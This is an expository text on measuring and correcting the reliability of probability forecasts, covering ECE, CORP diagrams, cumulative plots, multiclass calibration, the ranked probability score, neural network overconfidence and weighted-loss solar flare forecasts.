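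We can also compare the uncorrected ECE with the values that reliable forecasts would produce, using the same resampling as for consistency bars. In the ten-bin example, the ECE of reliable forecasts would exceed about 0.056 one time in twenty. Lane warns that such a test will reject almost any real model if the sample is big enough, since no model is perfectly reliable. With a large record, the size of the error matters more than whether the test detects it.

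ECE can also be low when errors are large. The 40 forecasts of 38% and 42% have an ECE of 0.18 when a bin boundary at 40% separates them, but zero when they share a bin, because the errors cancel. Errors can cancel even among identical forecasts if the event is more common than forecast for one kind of case and less common for another. Lane describes a variant of the reliability diagram that can reveal this by splitting each bin into two groups of cases with different inputs, but it requires the inputs as well as the forecasts.

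Finally, the ECE does not measure resolution, so a constant forecast of the base rate gets a perfect score of zero. Low values are especially easy to reach when events are rare. For example, always forecasting a zero probability of X-class flares gives an ECE of only about 0.026.

### Letting the data choose the bins

The paper on the Niamey forecasts proposes a method called CORP, which doesn't require choosing bins. The name stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The method assumes that the true frequency of the event never falls as the forecast rises, so an event must be at least as common after a forecast of 50% as after one of 30%.

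The algorithm sorts the forecasts in increasing order and treats each one as its own group, except that forecasts with the same value share a group. In a group with a single forecast, the observed frequency is the outcome, 0 or 1. Whenever a group has a higher frequency than the next one, the algorithm merges them and gives the merged group the average of their frequencies, weighted by size. It continues until no group has a higher frequency than the next.

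For example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 might have outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1. The outcome falls from 1 to 0 between the forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5, which breaks the rule, so the algorithm merges these two forecasts and assigns each a frequency of 0.5. The sequence is now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, which never decreases, so the algorithm stops. A CORP diagram plots these recalibrated values against the original forecasts, and its flat stretches are the bins.

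We can now calculate three Brier scores:

original forecasts: (0.1² + 0.7² + 0.5² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.1975

recalibrated forecasts: (0² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0²) / 4 = 0.125

base rate of 0.5: 0.25

As in the previous section, differences between these scores give the terms of the decomposition. Miscalibration is 0.1975 − 0.125 = 0.0725, discrimination is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, and uncertainty is 0.25. The original score, 0.1975, is exactly 0.0725 − 0.125 + 0.25.

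These terms have the same roles as Murphy's reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and they equal his if the observed frequency never falls as the forecast value rises. In this example it does fall, and Murphy's formula, applied to the four separate values, would give a resolution of 0.25, the highest possible, only because no two forecasts are alike. CORP avoids this by merging the forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5.

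Four forecasts are still too few to show whether the forecaster is reliable. Even a perfectly reliable forecaster would have a measured miscalibration of at least 0.0725 under any of the 16 possible patterns of outcomes, and about 0.13 on average. Like the ECE, CORP's miscalibration is too high in small samples, because the algorithm fits the recalibrated values to the same outcomes it then uses to score them.

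With 92 forecasts the method is more informative. These are the results for Niamey:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's weather model, 52 runs | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| The same model after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Reference forecast from past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
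| Statistical model using past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The uncorrected weather model did worse than the base rate because its miscalibration outweighed its discrimination. The CORP diagram shows the miscalibration, with rain on only 12.5% of days when the forecast was between 17% and 38%, and on 48% of days when it was between 40% and 81%. The corrected weather model and the statistical model were about equally reliable, but the statistical model discriminated much better.

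Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested CORP on simulated forecasts whose true frequencies they knew. It generally estimated those frequencies more accurately than fixed or equally filled bins did. When the true curve was nearly flat, however, using very few bins was slightly more accurate.

CORP's assumption that observed frequencies never fall as forecast probabilities rise is usually reasonable, and it prevents the spikes that small bins produce. But it can hide cases where the frequencies do fall. For the forecaster in the previous section who was always wrong, CORP merges all the forecasts into one group at the base rate and measures no discrimination, although reversing the forecasts would make them perfect.

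CORP diagrams can include consistency bands around the diagonal, which show where the curve might fall if the forecasts are reliable, and confidence bands around the estimated curve, which show where the true curve might be. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) gives an algorithm for consistency bands that recomputes the curve from resampled outcomes and takes the range at each forecast value separately. Because the 90% level applies to each value separately, a reliable forecaster's curve will leave a 90% band somewhere more than 10% of the time.

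### Plots without bins

Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, also avoids bins, but without assuming that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The method sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and keeps a running sum of outcome minus forecast, divided by the total number of forecasts. The plot shows this sum against the share of forecasts included so far.

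The slope shows how unreliable the forecasts are. Where it is zero, the forecasts match the frequencies. A slope of 0.1 means the event is ten percentage points more common than forecast, and a negative slope means it is less common. The height at any point depends on all the lower forecasts, so it reveals little about the forecasts at that point.

In the faulty record from the previous section, it rained on 20% of the days with a forecast of 10%, so over those 50 days the plot rises from 0 to 0.05. It rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 60%, so over the other 50 it falls to −0.05. To show what chance could do, Tygert draws a triangle at the start of the plot. Its height is the standard deviation that the final total would have if the forecasts were reliable:

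√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / N

Here that is 0.041. The drop of 0.10 over the second half is more than twice that, which is good evidence that the 60% forecasts were too high. For the four forecasts in the CORP example, the triangle is 0.21 high and the plot never rises above 0.15, so the plot gives no evidence of unreliability.

Tygert compared the methods on simulated forecasts. With 1,000 or 10,000 forecasts, both binned and cumulative plots worked well. With 100, the cumulative plot was easier to interpret in one of the tests. It showed roughly the right error for forecasts below 20% and above 80%, and showed that there was too little data to find an error in between. But even when forecasts are perfectly reliable, the cumulative plot follows a random walk, which often seems to drift for a while, so only long, steep stretches are convincing evidence of error.

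*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* recommends cumulative methods as standard practice, while Tygert's earlier paper says the choice may be a matter of convenience. One practical advantage of a CORP diagram is that someone who receives a forecast of 60% can read the corresponding observed frequency directly from it. On a cumulative plot, they would have to estimate a slope.

### Neighbouring places and successive days

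The calculations so far treat every forecast as a separate piece of evidence. But weather systems cover large areas and can last for days, so if a forecast is too high in one town today, it will probably be too high in the next town and again tomorrow. Whether forecasts count as separate evidence depends on whether their errors (outcome minus forecast) are correlated. Even when wet days cluster, the errors of successive one-day forecasts can be independent if the forecasts fully account for the clustering.

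Correlated errors reduce the amount of evidence. If the errors at any two of m places have correlation r, then for estimating an average error the m places are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 places are worth about two, and adding more barely helps. For successive days, if the correlation is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each further day, a long record is worth about a third of its length.

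The Met Office's example diagram combines all the grid points in North America over 16 years. If there were 1,000 grid points, each season would contribute 16,000 pairs of forecast and outcome, but they would come from only 16 years. Consistency bars calculated as if the pairs were independent would be far too narrow.

Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, measured the effect of correlation over time. They simulated 1,000 series of perfectly reliable forecasts, each 400 time steps long, and added 90% consistency bars that ignored the correlation. The bars contained the observed frequencies only 54–67% of the time, and only 45–60% when the correlation was stronger. An analyst using these bars would often reject reliable forecasts.

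Their remedy is to resample whole series instead of single cases. The method uses a Fourier transform to break the series into waves, then shifts the waves at random to produce new series with similar correlations. With suitable settings, the resulting bars contained the observed frequencies 87–91% of the time. In wind power forecasts for western Denmark, the bars were wider for a period with 800 forecasts than for two periods with 600, because the correlation was stronger in the period with 800.

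Pinson and colleagues suggest that correlation may often be a smaller problem for yes-or-no events, since the forecasts in any one bin may be scattered across the record. They still advise checking for it. Solar flares, for example, can be correlated because one active region can produce them for days. Resampling whole weeks or years, with all the places kept together, is a simpler way to preserve the correlation. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that the bands on CORP diagrams also assume independent, or at least interchangeable, cases.

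### What to report

Lane counts 82 major metrics of calibration, and researchers have been adding about ten a year. Most of them measure the distance between a reliability curve and the diagonal in some way, so reporting several adds little. Combining measures of different properties is more useful. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) recommend a CORP reliability diagram, a ROC curve for discrimination, and a curve that shows the forecast's average score at each decision threshold.

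A report also needs at least one proper score, alongside the base rate's score. Two are better, since they can rank forecasts differently. In the flare comparison, a Korean forecast had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but its logarithmic penalty was infinite because it had given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. Splitting the Brier score into miscalibration and discrimination shows why one forecast beats another. When there are too many forecasters for separate diagrams, the 2023 paper plots discrimination against miscalibration, with one point for each forecaster.

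A reliability diagram should include a histogram of the forecasts and consistency bars, and the report should explain how the bars allow for dependence between cases. The report should also give the base rate, the number of events, and the number of separate days, seasons or years the forecasts cover. If it includes an ECE, it should state the binning rule and the ECE that reliable forecasts would get by chance.

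Even a complete report mostly describes typical cases. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) note in *Calibrated and uncertain?* that measures averaged over a whole test set are insensitive to outliers. If 10 of 10,000 test cases are unusual, being completely wrong about all 10 would change the ECE by at most 0.001.

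## How is reliability judged when there are more than two categories?

A forecast with two categories needs only one number, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. With three or more categories, a network can get one probability right and the others wrong, so reliability can be defined in several ways. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes three definitions, which are equivalent for two categories but not for more.

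### Three definitions

Top-category reliability concerns only the highest probability in each forecast. Among all the cases where the highest probability was 60%, the favoured category should occur about 60% of the time, whichever category it was:

P(outcome = top category | highest probability = p) = p

Category-by-category reliability applies the yes-or-no definition to each category k separately. Whenever above-normal temperature gets 20%, for instance, it should follow about 20% of the time, whatever the other two probabilities were:

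P(outcome = k | p_k = p) = p, for every k

Full-vector reliability compares only cases that received exactly the same set of probabilities, and requires the frequency of every category to match:

P(outcome = k | forecast = (p_1, …, p_K)) = p_k, for every k

Machine-learning researchers call these confidence calibration, classwise calibration and multiclass (or canonical) calibration.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for below-, near- and above-normal temperature every month, while the true frequencies are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The top category, below normal, is perfectly reliable because it occurs in 50% of months, as forecast. But above-normal months are four times as common as forecast, and near-normal months are only a quarter as common. The forecast averages 0.76 on Brier's original score, which covers every category and where lower is better. Giving each category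 one third would score 0.67, so a forecast with a reliable top category can still score worse than equal probabilities.

Checking each category separately would expose these errors, but it can miss others. Here is a forecaster who uses three forecasts equally often:

| Forecast (below, near, above) | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |

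Below-normal months happen 60% of the time when their forecast probability is 60%. Two forecasts give them a 20% chance, and they happen 40% of the time after one and never after the other, which averages to 20%. The same is true of the other two categories, so all three reliability diagrams are perfect, as is the diagram for the top category. But anyone who receives the last forecast will prepare for a 20% chance of a below-normal month when the actual chance is zero. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with six forecasts.

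Full-vector reliability implies the other two kinds, but category-by-category reliability does not guarantee a reliable top category. In a counterexample from a survey by Silva Filho and colleagues, one category is given a 40% probability in 20 cases and occurs in 8 of them, which is exactly 40%. In 10 of those cases, 40% is the highest probability, and the category occurs 3 times instead of the expected 4. In the other 10, a different category has 60%, and the category with 40% occurs 5 times. The errors cancel across all 20 cases, but a check of the top category includes the 40% forecasts from only the first 10. Silva Filho and colleagues describe such cases as rare.

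### Why machine-learning papers report the top category

Checking only the top category, the one given the highest probability, reduces any forecast to a yes-or-no question about whether that category occurred. A researcher can then use an ordinary reliability diagram and ECE, however many categories there are. *Calibrate* (2022) calls top-category calibration the most common type, and Pavlovic (2025) notes in *Understanding Model Calibration* that the ECE is still widely used although several papers argue against it. An ECE given without further explanation in a machine-learning paper usually refers to the top category.

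Checking only the top category is reasonable for a program that labels photographs, where the user mostly wants to know whether the label is right. Forecasters often care about a less likely category. The Sun produces no flare of class M or above on about 79% of days, so "no large flare" will be the top category in most forecasts. A check of the top category would rarely test the probability of an X-class flare, which matters most to someone protecting a satellite. Vaicenavicius and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car. One classifier gives a 90% chance that the road is empty and a 10% chance that there is a person on it, while another gives a 90% chance that it is empty and a 10% chance that there is an animal on it. The usual checks treat these outputs as identical, although the car might need to respond differently.

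The top-category check also pools forecasts with different top categories, so their errors can cancel out. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, imagine patients who each receive a most likely diagnosis with a stated probability of 60%. Half are told they have one disease, and 20% of them do. The other half are told they have another, and all of them do. Overall, 60% of the diagnoses are correct, so the forecasts pass the check, but 60% is far from the actual rate in either group. Gupta and Ramdas propose checking the top probability separately for each top category.

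The same problem appears, in a milder form, in a neural network that sorts small images into ten classes. When the network's highest probability was between 50% and 60%, that probability averaged 54.5%, and nearly the same share of predictions were correct. But within that bin, predictions of one class were correct only about 20% of the time, and predictions of another about 90%. Across four network designs, measuring the error separately for each predicted class often gave an ECE two to three times as high.

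In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) applied a simple recalibration to another network and tested it on the same images. A test of the top category did not reject reliability at the 1% level, though it would have at the 5% level (p = 0.017). The category-by-category test rejected it at both levels (p < 0.0001). The network's probabilities were systematically too high for one category and too low for another.

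Kull and colleagues also define a category-by-category ECE, the average of the ECEs for the separate categories. With many categories it can look small because most of the probabilities it averages are close to zero. The gaps across all the categories can add up to at most 2, so with 100 categories their average cannot exceed 0.02, and a low value does not show that most of the probabilities are good. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* by Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) reports a network with 100 image classes that has a top-category ECE of 21.7% and a category-by-category error of 0.61%.

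### Too many possible forecasts

To test full-vector reliability directly, we need enough cases with the same or nearly the same set of probabilities. If we round each probability to a multiple of one ninth, a yes-or-no forecast has only 10 possible values. With K categories, there are (K + 8)! / (9! (K − 1)!) possible forecasts, which is the number of ways to share nine ninths among the K categories.

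| Categories | Possible forecasts | Cases needed for 100 of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 55 | 5,500 |
| 4 | 220 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 715 | 71,500 |
| 10 | 48,620 | 4,862,000 |

At one forecast a day, the record would have to span 15 years for three categories and almost 200 years for five. Gupta and Ramdas consider full-vector reliability infeasible to verify with as few as four or five categories. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error* (Bairaktari and Nguyen, 2025) cites a theoretical result that the number of cases needed to test for perfect reliability grows exponentially with the number of categories under one natural measure of error.

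In practice forecasters use only some of the possible forecasts, so the problem is often less severe than it appears from the table. Analysts can also merge categories. Vaicenavicius and colleagues combined ten image classes into three groups, then drew arrows on a triangle from the average forecast in each bin to the observed frequencies. A merged forecast can look reliable when the original is not, because merging hides errors within a group.

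*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that uses no bins. It divides the record into five parts. For each part, it trains a program on the other four to predict the outcome from the forecast's whole set of probabilities, then measures how much the program's corrections improve the score on the part left out. With the Brier score, a perfect correction would improve the score by exactly the reliability penalty. Real corrections are imperfect, so the estimate is too low on average. A clearly positive estimate is therefore evidence of unreliability, but one near zero may only mean that the program failed to find the errors.

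Berta and colleagues tested how much of the error the method finds by taking the forecasts of 168 real classifiers with 3 to 26 categories and simulating new outcomes from known frequencies. In the median case, the method recovered 72% of the average absolute error but only 30% of the squared error. Absolute error is easier to estimate because the correction only has to move each probability in the right direction, while the estimate of squared error also depends on how far each probability moves. An older method that smooths the data instead of binning them overestimated the error 99% of the time.

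### The calibration simplex

A two-dimensional picture can show a whole three-category forecast, because the three probabilities add up to 1. Wilks calls his version the calibration simplex in *An Extension of the Reliability Diagram for 3-Category Probability Forecasts*. It is a triangle with a corner for each category. A forecast that gives one category all the probability lies at that category's corner, and a forecast of equal thirds lies at the centre. The more probability a forecast gives to a category, the closer it lies to that corner.

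Wilks rounds each probability to the nearest ninth, which gives the 55 possible forecasts in the table above, and draws a hexagon for each. The area of the dot in a hexagon is proportional to the number of times the forecaster used that forecast, so the hexagons for unused forecasts are empty. The dots serve the same purpose as the histogram under a reliability diagram. If nearly all the forecasts are close to equal thirds, the diagram has one large dot in the middle and a few small ones around it. Sharper forecasts spread the dots towards the corners.

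If the forecasts in a hexagon are reliable, the dot is at the hexagon's centre. Otherwise the dot moves towards the categories that occurred more often than forecast. For example, if above-normal temperature was 20 percentage points more common than forecast and the other two categories were each 10 points less common, the dot moves straight towards the "above" corner. Each hexagon has its own scale for these errors, so we cannot read the observed frequencies from the dot's position in the large triangle.

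The direction in which the dots move shows what is wrong:

- If the forecasts are overconfident, the dots move towards the centre of the triangle, since the true frequencies are closer to equal thirds than the forecasts were.
- If they are underconfident, the dots move outwards.
- If the forecaster gives one category too much probability throughout, all the dots move away from its corner.

The simplex also shows the error that did not appear in three separate reliability diagrams. In the example with forecasts of 60%, 20% and 20%, the three dots would all move sideways, in the same direction around the centre. Wilks objects to separate diagrams because they leave out how the probabilities of different categories are related.

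Small dots need caution because they represent few forecasts. In his diagrams of US temperature and rainfall forecasts one to two weeks ahead, Wilks left out any forecast used fewer than 20 times. If 20 independent forecasts each give three categories equal probability, and the forecasts are reliable, each category's observed frequency still has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. An R package draws the simplex and, according to RDocumentation, calculates for each hexagon how likely the mismatch between forecast and observed frequencies would be if the forecasts were reliable. With 55 hexagons in use, two or three would be expected to fail a test at the 5% level by chance, even if all the forecasts were reliable.

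Rounding forecasts also creates small errors, as plotting a bin at its midpoint does on a reliability diagram. A reliable forecast of 60% is rounded to the hexagon for five ninths, or 55.6%, so it looks about 4 points too low. By default, the R package uses each hexagon's average forecast instead. R Documentation's *calibration_simplex* page says the package mirrors Wilks's triangle, so readers should check which corner is which.

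### The ranked probability score

The categories below, near and above normal have a natural order, which the simplex and the Brier score do not reflect. If the month turns out above normal, forecasts of (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) both get 0.42 on Brier's original scale, although the first put more of its remaining probability on near normal, the category next to the correct one.

The ranked probability score (RPS) takes the order into account by using cumulative probabilities. Let P_m be the total probability of the first m categories, and let O_m be 1 if the outcome was one of them and 0 if it was not. For K categories,

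RPS = Σ_{m=1}^{K} (P_m − O_m)²

Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. The last term is always zero because both totals have reached 1 by then. In the example above, the first forecast scores 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26 and the second scores 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41.

A forecast of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has cumulative probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If the month is above normal, the cumulative outcomes are 0, 0 and 1, and the score is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. If the month is below normal, the cumulative outcomes are all 1, and the score is 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89.

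| Outcome | RPS of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | RPS of equal thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Below | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Near | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Above | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The forecast gets the same score whether the month is near or above normal, even though it gave the two categories different probabilities. The two outcomes differ only in whether the month exceeded the boundary between them. The forecast put exactly half its probability on each side of that boundary, so its squared error there is 0.25 either way. A forecast of equal thirds scores best when the month is near normal, because the middle category is never more than one step from the others.

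Each term of the RPS is the Brier score for a forecast of whether the outcome falls in category m or lower. Because a sum of proper scores is proper, the RPS is proper too. Brown (2002) notes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* that the RPS also has a decomposition like the Brier score's.

Brown divides the sum by K − 1, so for three categories her scores are half of those here. In her example, a forecast of (0.20, 0.33, 0.47) scores 0.13 instead of 0.26 when the middle category occurs. Anyone comparing published scores should check which version each one uses.

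The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) is the same under both conventions, because it is a ratio:

RPSS = 1 − (mean RPS of the forecasts) / (mean RPS of the reference)

When the categories are thirds of the climate record, the reference is usually a forecast of equal thirds. A single forecast of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for below, near and above normal has an RPSS of 0.48 if above normal occurs and −0.60 if below normal does. Over several forecasts, we must average the forecast scores and the reference scores separately before taking their ratio. If the same forecast is given for two months, one above normal and the other near normal, the RPSS is 1 − 0.29/0.389 = 0.25. Averaging the two months' skill scores instead would give only 0.09.

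Even good forecasts can have a low RPSS. If a forecast of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) is perfectly reliable, its average RPS is 0.2 × 0.89 + 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.41. A forecast of equal thirds would average 0.456 over the same months, so the RPSS is only 0.10. Like the Brier skill score, the RPSS does not separate reliability from resolution, so sharper but overconfident forecasts could also score 0.10.

### Cumulative reliability

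Cumulative probabilities can also be used to check reliability with a single curve. Camporeale, Carè and Borovsky (2017) did this in *Classification of Solar Wind with Machine Learning*, using a method from Hamill's 1997 work on weather forecasts. They sorted the solar wind, a stream of charged particles from the Sun, into four types by origin: eruptions, coronal holes, regions where the magnetic field reverses, and streamer belts. Their model was a Gaussian process, which bases its probabilities on similar past cases, rather than a neural network, but the check works on probabilities from any model.

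If four categories are numbered 1 to 4, a forecast of (0.3, 0.5, 0, 0.2) has cumulative probabilities of 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 and 1. Percentiles 1 to 30 of this forecast are therefore in category 1, percentiles 31 to 80 in category 2, and percentiles 81 to 100 in category 4. For each percentile, a curve shows how often, across all cases, the observed category was below the category at that percentile of the case's forecast. Reliable forecasts should follow the diagonal.

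Taken literally, this rule puts even reliable forecasts below the diagonal. If the forecast (0.3, 0.5, 0, 0.2) is reliable, the outcome is lower than category 2, the category listed at the 50th percentile, only 30% of the time. To correct this, we also count a fraction of the cases where the outcome equals the listed category. Category 2 runs from the 30th percentile to the 80th, and 20 of those 50 percentiles lie below the 50th, so we count 20/50 of the cases in which category 2 occurred. This adds 0.4 × 50% = 20%, which brings the total to the required 50%.

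Camporeale and colleagues report a curve close to the diagonal, with small deviations in opposite directions below and above the 50th percentile. Because their model was usually very confident, applying the rule literally would have put the curve far below the diagonal, so their calculation probably handled ties in some such way. They split 8,951 hourly measurements into training and test cases at random, so neighbouring hours could fall in different sets. This makes the test easier than classifying a new period.

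Types of solar wind have no natural order, unlike temperature categories. Fully reliable forecasts pass the check however the types are ordered, but unreliable ones might pass in one order and fail in another.

Even with ordered categories, a perfect curve does not prove reliability. Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, makes this point about the rank histogram, a closely related plot that should be flat when forecasts are reliable. Errors after different forecasts can cancel, as in this example, where the two forecasts are equally common:

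| Forecast (below, near, above) | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |

At the 20th percentile, the curve is the average of 40% and 0%, which is 20%, so it lies on the diagonal there, as it does at every other percentile. An ordinary reliability diagram for each boundary between categories would reveal the problem. The second forecast gives a 40% chance that the month will be near normal or below, but this happens only 25% of the time.

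## Are a network's probabilities reliable after training, and how are they corrected?

In theory, training makes a network's probabilities reliable. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper score, so the expected loss is lowest when the network forecasts the true frequency of every category for every set of inputs. A network at this minimum would have full-vector reliability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call this a standard result in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, but the large networks they tested gave probabilities that were much too high.

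The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the true frequencies, that there is enough data to estimate them, that training doesn't also fit the noise in the data, and that the loss is unaltered. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose an input takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the event happens in 10%, 10% and 70% of those cases. A single-layer network must change the log-odds of its forecast p, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 2. Even with unlimited data, its cross-entropy is lowest when it forecasts about 4%, 22% and 64%. The event then happens in only 10% of the cases where the network forecasts 22%. Adding layers would remove this error.

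But when data are limited, a very flexible network can learn to make forecasts that are far too confident on new cases. Hardly any two cases in a real record have identical inputs, so each set of inputs comes with a single outcome. The network can then give every past case its own probability and reach a training loss of zero by forecasting 100% for whatever happened.

Once the highest logit belongs to the correct category in every training case, multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first category is correct, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.14, and tripling them lowers it to 0.05. Training therefore keeps pushing the top probability towards 1, even though the choice of category no longer changes. On new cases the top category is sometimes wrong, and the inflated logits make the loss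 on those errors larger.

We cannot detect this overconfidence from the training data, because a network's last layer can multiply all the logits by any constant, and training has already found the constant that fits those data best. To measure or correct the overconfidence, we need cases not used in training.

### Accuracy and reliability moved apart

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave reliable probabilities for yes-or-no questions. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet. Both sorted small photographs into 100 classes. LeNet's average top probability was close to the share of images it classified correctly, while the ResNet was more accurate but much too confident. The expected calibration error (ECE) for the top class was 4.9% for LeNet and 16.5% for the ResNet. Across 19 combinations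 of network and data set, most ECEs were between 4% and 10%.

Guo and colleagues then varied the network's design and found that ECE rose when they added layers or widened them. It also rose with batch normalization, which standardizes the numbers passing between layers during training, even though accuracy improved slightly. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered ECE and continued to lower it well after accuracy had peaked. Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these features causes miscalibration.

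A network's accuracy can improve while its probabilities become less reliable. In one training run, the error rate and the cross-entropy on test images both dropped immediately when the researchers reduced the learning rate. For the rest of that stage, the cross-entropy rose again while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Anyone who chose the most accurate version of the network would therefore have chosen one with unreliable probabilities.

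It is no longer safe to assume that a particular network is overconfident, though that was a fair summary of modern networks in 2017. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are better calibrated than convolutional networks, the type Guo and colleagues tested on images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found recent models underconfident on data like those they had trained on. In some other domains, it found convolutional networks more reliable than transformers.

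The number of training passes over the data may affect calibration more than the network's design does. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that large models often see each training example only once, which gives them little chance to memorize outcomes, and that such models are often well calibrated. Fine-tuning them for a specific task usually means many passes over a smaller data set, and several studies have found that this undoes the good calibration. Most networks that forecast weather categories or flares also make many passes over a modest record.

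### Refine first, then calibrate

The usual protection against overfitting is early stopping. After each pass over the training data, the program computes the loss on separate validation data, and when training ends, it keeps the version of the network with the lowest validation loss. Berta and colleagues show that this version is a compromise, because the loss is the sum of a reliability penalty and what they call refinement error, which in Murphy's terms is uncertainty minus resolution. In their example, a network sorting images into ten classes, the reliability penalty began to grow while the refinement error was still falling, so the version with the lowest loss came after reliability was at its best but before resolution was.

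A simple correction after training can remove most of the reliability penalty, but it cannot add resolution. Berta and colleagues therefore stop training when refinement error is lowest, then correct the probabilities. They estimate refinement error after each pass by fitting a correction called temperature scaling to the validation data and recording the remaining loss.

Two types of network were trained ten times on each of three image collections. Correcting the version with the lowest validation loss improved its cross-entropy on test images, and choosing the version with the lowest validation loss after correction generally improved it further. On 196 data sets of numerical and categorical records, choosing by corrected loss helped in most cases with at least 10,000 examples, but the results for smaller data sets were noisier and less clear, which is a drawback for forecasters with short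 records.

The paper also describes a theoretical case in which multiplying the log-odds by a single number fully corrects the forecasts. Suppose events and non-events are equally common, and a measurement x follows a bell curve centred on 1 before events and on −1 before non-events, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The true log-odds of an event are then 2x. A network that outputs log-odds of 4x ranks every case correctly but is overconfident. At x = 0.5, it forecasts 88% when the true probability is 73%. Halving its log-odds makes it perfectly reliable at every x. Berta and colleagues prove that a single multiplier is enough for any number of inputs if the two outcomes are equally common. Otherwise, the correction also needs a constant term.

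### How a weighted loss inflated flare forecasts

The need for a constant term is clearest when someone has altered the loss. Only 3.2% of the cases in the flare data described earlier precede a flare of class M or above. A network trained on them with ordinary cross-entropy would seldom give such a flare a probability above 50%, so a program that picks the more probable outcome would almost always predict no such flare. To prevent this, Nishizuka, Sugiura and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Flare Net (DeFN) Model for Solar Flare Prediction*, multiplied the loss for flare cases by 50.

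To see what a weight does, take many cases with identical inputs, in which the event happens with frequency q. If the loss for events has weight w, the average loss for a forecast p is

−wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the slope with respect to p to zero gives

wq/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p)

and therefore

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q)

The left side is the forecast odds and the fraction on the right is the true odds, so the forecast odds are w times the true odds. An event with a 2% base rate has true odds of 1 to 49. With a weight of 49, the forecast odds become 1 to 1, and the network forecasts 50%. Including each event 49 times in the training data would have the same effect.

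The table shows the forecasts of a perfectly trained network with two different weights.

| True probability | Forecast with weight 12 | Forecast with weight 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 34% |
| 2% | 20% | 51% |
| 10% | 57% | 85% |
| 30% | 84% | 96% |

Deep Flare Net's results fit this pattern. Its developers trained it on data from 2010 to 2014 and tested it on 31,336 cases from 2015. It forecast more than a 50% chance of a flare of class M or above in 5,345 cases, but such a flare followed in only 963 of them, or 18%. By the formula, a 50% forecast from this network corresponds to a true probability of about 2%, so its forecasts above 50% include every case with more than about a 2% chance of a flare.

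Deep Flare Net's developers chose the network by its true skill statistic, which is the share of flare cases that got a warning minus the share of quiet cases that did. Its 963 correct warnings covered 95% of flare cases, and its 4,382 false alarms covered 14% of quiet ones, for a score of 0.80. This score favours overforecasting when events are rare. There were 30 quiet cases for every flare, so one extra hit raised the score as much as avoiding 30 false alarms. The network did what its designers wanted as a yes-or-no warning system, but its probabilities were unreliable, and its points on the reliability diagram lay below the no-skill line.

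In 2020, Nishizuka and colleagues built DeFN-R, a version of their network for probability forecasts, with equal weights for both outcomes. They report a Brier skill score of 0.30 for class M and above, and 0.41 for class C and above. The area under the ROC curve for the M-class forecasts was 0.96 with the earlier version and 0.93 with DeFN-R, while for class C it was 0.89 with both. The two versions were almost equally good at ranking flare cases above quiet ones.

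If only the weight had changed and both networks had trained perfectly, the M-class area would have stayed the same, because multiplying all the odds by 50 keeps the forecasts in the same order. But the developers also retuned the layers, and training involves chance, so the small drop doesn't show that equal weights harm discrimination. The skill scores also warrant some caution, because the group used the 2015 data for both validation and testing. When they moved the boundary between the training and test periods, the skill ranged from 0.23 to 0.30 for class M and from 0.35 to 0.46 for class C.

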